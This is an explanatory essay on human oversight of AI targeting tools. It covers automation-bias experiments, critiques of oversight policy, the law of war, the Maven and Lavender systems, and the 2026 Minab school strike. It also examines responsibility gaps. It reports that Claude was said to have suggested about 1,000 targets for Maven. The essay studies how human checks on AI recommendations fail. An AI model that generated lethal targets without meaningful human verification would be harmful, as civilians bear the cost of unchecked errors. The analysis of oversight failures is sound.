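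Both over-reliance on automated systems and rejection of their output have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot air-defence system contributed to three deaths, partly because standard practice favoured its automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

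Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together, with a person nearly always making the final decision. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

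The average combines cases with opposite results. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one of the pooled papers, which used the same design for several tasks, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. But when the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people managed 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

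Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the machine. If so, a person's approval is most useful where she could have done the work herself, and least useful where an institution bought the software because its staff were worse at the task than the software. This fits the finding that most judges who overrode a bail score made worse decisions. Showing people an explanation of the AI's advice, or how confident it was, made no significant difference to performance on average. These results concern only performance, so they don't count against keeping a person involved for other reasons, such as having someone to answer for the result.

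#### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to war, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still being tested.

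People changed their answer 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Moderate knowledge may therefore make people more likely to defer. But some of the advice was correct, so people who switched may have been fixing a mistake.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues measured errors directly by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%.

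This is the best evidence so far that military training might protect people from automation bias, but it is limited. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The gap in errors remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the study could not show that training caused it. The cadets were also students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake.

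Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in four-ninths of rounds, which would give about 524 trials. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included trials where the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice and there was nothing to change. The reported rates of switching to wrong advice may likewise be too low, because a cadet who had already made the AI's mistake could not switch to it.

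The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the source as extensively tested. The researchers had decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. They consider the cadets' response a sign of well-judged trust, but officers who respond to assurances in this way are at risk if the assurances are false.

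A trial with doctors gives less reason to rely on training. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those given unaltered advice.

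### When approval excuses the tool

Many governments require human oversight of the algorithms they use. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may override its decisions, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide any of these safeguards.

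He thinks the policies also do harm, because they let an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. If critics complain that an algorithm makes mistakes, the agency can reply that an official checks every result, and if a mistake gets through, it can blame the official. The official then takes most of the blame despite having the least power over the algorithm, and the managers who chose it and the company that sold it avoid responsibility for its faults.

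Green wants agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before an agency could use the algorithm. An army would probably not publish how it selects targets, but it could test its own officers by planting errors in practice target lists and counting how many they catch. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

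Reliability may be too high a standard, since unaided officials aren't reliable either. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people usually did better with AI than without it, so a good tool with flawed human oversight could still be better than officials alone. Green's argument is stronger against a bad tool, because the agency is then counting on people to catch the tool's mistakes.

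### What the law of war asks a commander to judge

A commander who approves a target also has legal duties that an official approving a benefit does not. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as binding.

The rule of *distinction* requires commanders to direct attacks only at military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Commanders must also take precautions, which under the protocol include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

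Distinction depends largely on facts, which software can help to establish, but it also requires some judgement. A school can become a military target if soldiers fire from its roof. Under the protocol, commanders must presume that a school is civilian when they are in doubt, so someone has to judge what counts as doubt.

Proportionality is much harder to calculate. Suppose a strike on a radar station is likely to kill four people who live next door. Software can estimate the number of deaths from the size of the blast and the time of day, but it cannot calculate whether destroying the radar justifies them, because the law doesn't set how many deaths a given military advantage is worth. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information he had. An army could fix a number of acceptable deaths in advance, but that number would sometimes be too high, such as when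 the radar is about to be abandoned.

The main American policy on machines and the use of force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that a commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and how to use the weapon. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. For example, a ship's crew may switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically, since nobody could approve each shot in time.

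The directive covers weapons and barely addresses software that recommends targets to people. An officer who signs a list of a thousand targets has, in some sense, made a human decision about force, but the phrase "appropriate levels" does not specify how long the officer should spend on each target.

### Maven and Lavender

The American military's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the technology company Palantir. The software grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video automatically. The Pentagon's AI chief said the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

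Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and intelligence records, and shows planners the result. Staff enter potential targets, and the software helps them assess how well each one serves the operation's aims and list the targets by priority. People then review the proposed targets. The New Indian Express (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report from March that Maven both generated and ranked targets for the war with Iran. Public accounts do not explain which factors the ranking uses or how it weights them.

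Kahn and colleagues cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using the Maven software matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Some of those 2,000 were probably doing work that a computer does better, but a smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice something odd.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the war's first day. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) describes the Pentagon's plan to replace Anthropic's models in classified work.

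#### Scoring people in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Israel's Lavender system in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army used Lavender to score Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The system reportedly learned what to look for from data about known militants, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

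The officers said a check of several hundred cases had found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, the system marked about 3,700 wrongly. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks of the war, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. Such a limit would have replaced a judgement about each attack with a threshold.

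The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed proportionality for each strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

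Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the officers were anonymous and the army has not let independent investigators examine the system. But even in the account that Kahn and colleagues prefer, commanders make an important judgement before anyone looks at a name. If they decide that a certain level of confidence is enough, they have accepted a certain share of mistakes. An analyst who then applies that standard carefully will still approve some targets who are not militants.

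### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of the public evidence about why the school was hit comes from anonymous officials who took part in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives their account.

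Estimates of the death toll differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a count by Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Days after the strike, Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported an Iranian ambassador's statement that 150 students had died but could not confirm it. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the Iranian government's range as 168 to 180 and quotes a journalist who disputed it.

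#### A note in the wrong system

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. It operated openly, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main database the military uses to draw up targets, so the database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

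#### The first thousand targets

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express reports that planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, after negotiations with Iran collapsed. One team working around the clock for three days would have had a little over four minutes for each. This shows how quickly a large list uses up time for checking, but several teams can work at once, so it isn't an estimate of the time anyone spent on the school. A larger list also contains more mistakes at the same level of accuracy. If 99% of 1,000 entries are correct, ten are wrong.

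Staff at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They also said that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

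Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract. If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning as a sign the record was sound. The aircraft experiments cannot show how common such errors are, because they measured only what people did after receiving advice.

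#### Many reviews of one record

People approved the strike at several stages. Under American doctrine, a target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's classification stayed high throughout.

Several reviews are much safer than one only if the reviewers can fail independently. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a wrongly classified building. If they check it in unrelated ways, the chance that all five miss it is

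0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. If each of them simply looks up the same database entry and the entry is wrong, all five will almost certainly miss it.

Centcom's civilian-harm team used to map where civilians lived and worked and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced it from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed Minab, partly because commanders had not involved it in the planning. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the mistake. American doctrine also offers an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Centcom used it, and a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

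Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, also holds people responsible. The Decoder reports his view that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. His criticism doesn't rule out that the software contributed to the error. Maven could also have hidden the shortage of expertise he describes by making a small staff look sufficient.

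### What Arendt and Weizenbaum explain about Minab

Arendt's idea of defactualisation only partly fits Minab. An American analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike, and a database entry took the place of what he had seen. But the officials in Arendt's essay ignored accurate reports they had received. As far as anyone has reported, the planners at Centcom never saw the analyst's note, so they could not have ignored it.

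A similar mistake happened in 1999 without modern AI. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building. The databases meant to prevent this still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had questioned the target beforehand, but those doubts did not reach anyone in time to stop the strike. Since poor records and poor communication can evidently cause such a disaster without AI, it is hard to say how much Maven contributed at Minab.

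Arendt's explanation in terms of aims is more useful. She thought officials lost interest in what Vietnam was like because their policy didn't depend on it. At Minab, planners were under pressure to paralyse Iran's forces with a first blow before they could respond. The number of targets hit measures effort, as the Air Force's count of flights did in Vietnam, and a commander can reach 1,000 even if the list misidentifies some buildings. The schedule rewarded finishing the list and left little time to question an entry, which doesn't imply that anyone was indifferent to hitting a school.

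Weizenbaum's warning about the properties people attribute to computers closely fits the reports. Staff believed Maven could notice outdated information, though its maker says Maven was never responsible for doing so. His argument about incomprehensible programs explains less, because although Maven's ranking may be difficult to understand, the fatal error was in a simple label on a building, which an analyst could have checked against commercial satellite images.

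His distinction between deciding and choosing hardly applies to the approval itself. The reviewers thought there was no school, so nobody weighed the lives of schoolchildren against the value of a naval facility. A commander with excellent judgement might have approved the target from the same record. The choices that depended on values came earlier, when leaders decided how much checking to give up for speed and how many people to employ to prevent civilian deaths. The law requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on a timetable that their own leaders set. The duty would mean little if attackers could excuse poor verification by citing a shortage of time that they had created.

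An automatic comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts have proposed, could have flagged the site for a person to examine and might have saved the school. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. The functions also give staff more reason to expect a warning, so staff may become less inclined to check for themselves when none appears.

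### Who answers for the strike

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We usually blame a machine's maker or user because they could have predicted and controlled what it did. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, perhaps nobody could have predicted or controlled it, and it would be unfair to blame anyone.

Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers can say they warned the army that it might act unpredictably, and the commander can say he did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use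 such weapons.

One reply is that the commander remains answerable because he chose to use a weapon whose behaviour he could not predict. A man who drives without testing his brakes can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know they would fail. The law already holds commanders responsible for some acts they did not order, including crimes by their troops that they should have known about and failed to prevent. Sparrow considered this reply and thought that holding the commander responsible became unfair as weapons grew more autonomous, since he would be blamed for a decision that was not his. That seems right only if the commander had no good reason to expect trouble, because if he knew the weapon was unpredictable, he risked other people's lives by using it.

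At Minab, people approved the target and the missiles went where people had sent them. No published evidence suggests that an AI system decided to attack by itself, so Minab was not the kind of case Sparrow had in mind. Responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed, including those who left the database entry uncorrected, the officials who cut the civilian-harm team, the leaders who set the timetable and the commanders who approved the list. Each can blame someone else, as Australian ministers and officials did over Robodebt. The last person to approve the target is the easiest to blame, as Green feared, but may have had the least chance to discover the error.

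The matter is also hard to settle legally, because an honest mistake, even a careless one, is not usually a war crime. United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though their report is not binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

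Commanders who are accountable in principle may never be held to account. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after people misidentified the target, and the Pentagon later announced that it would punish no one. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Congress could better judge whether it is enough if it knew what the people who approved the Minab strike had checked.

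The Pentagon has been slow to provide that information. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed an intelligence review of the attack. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold the main report until after the elections at the earliest. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so the 30 days might not have begun even if the provision became law.
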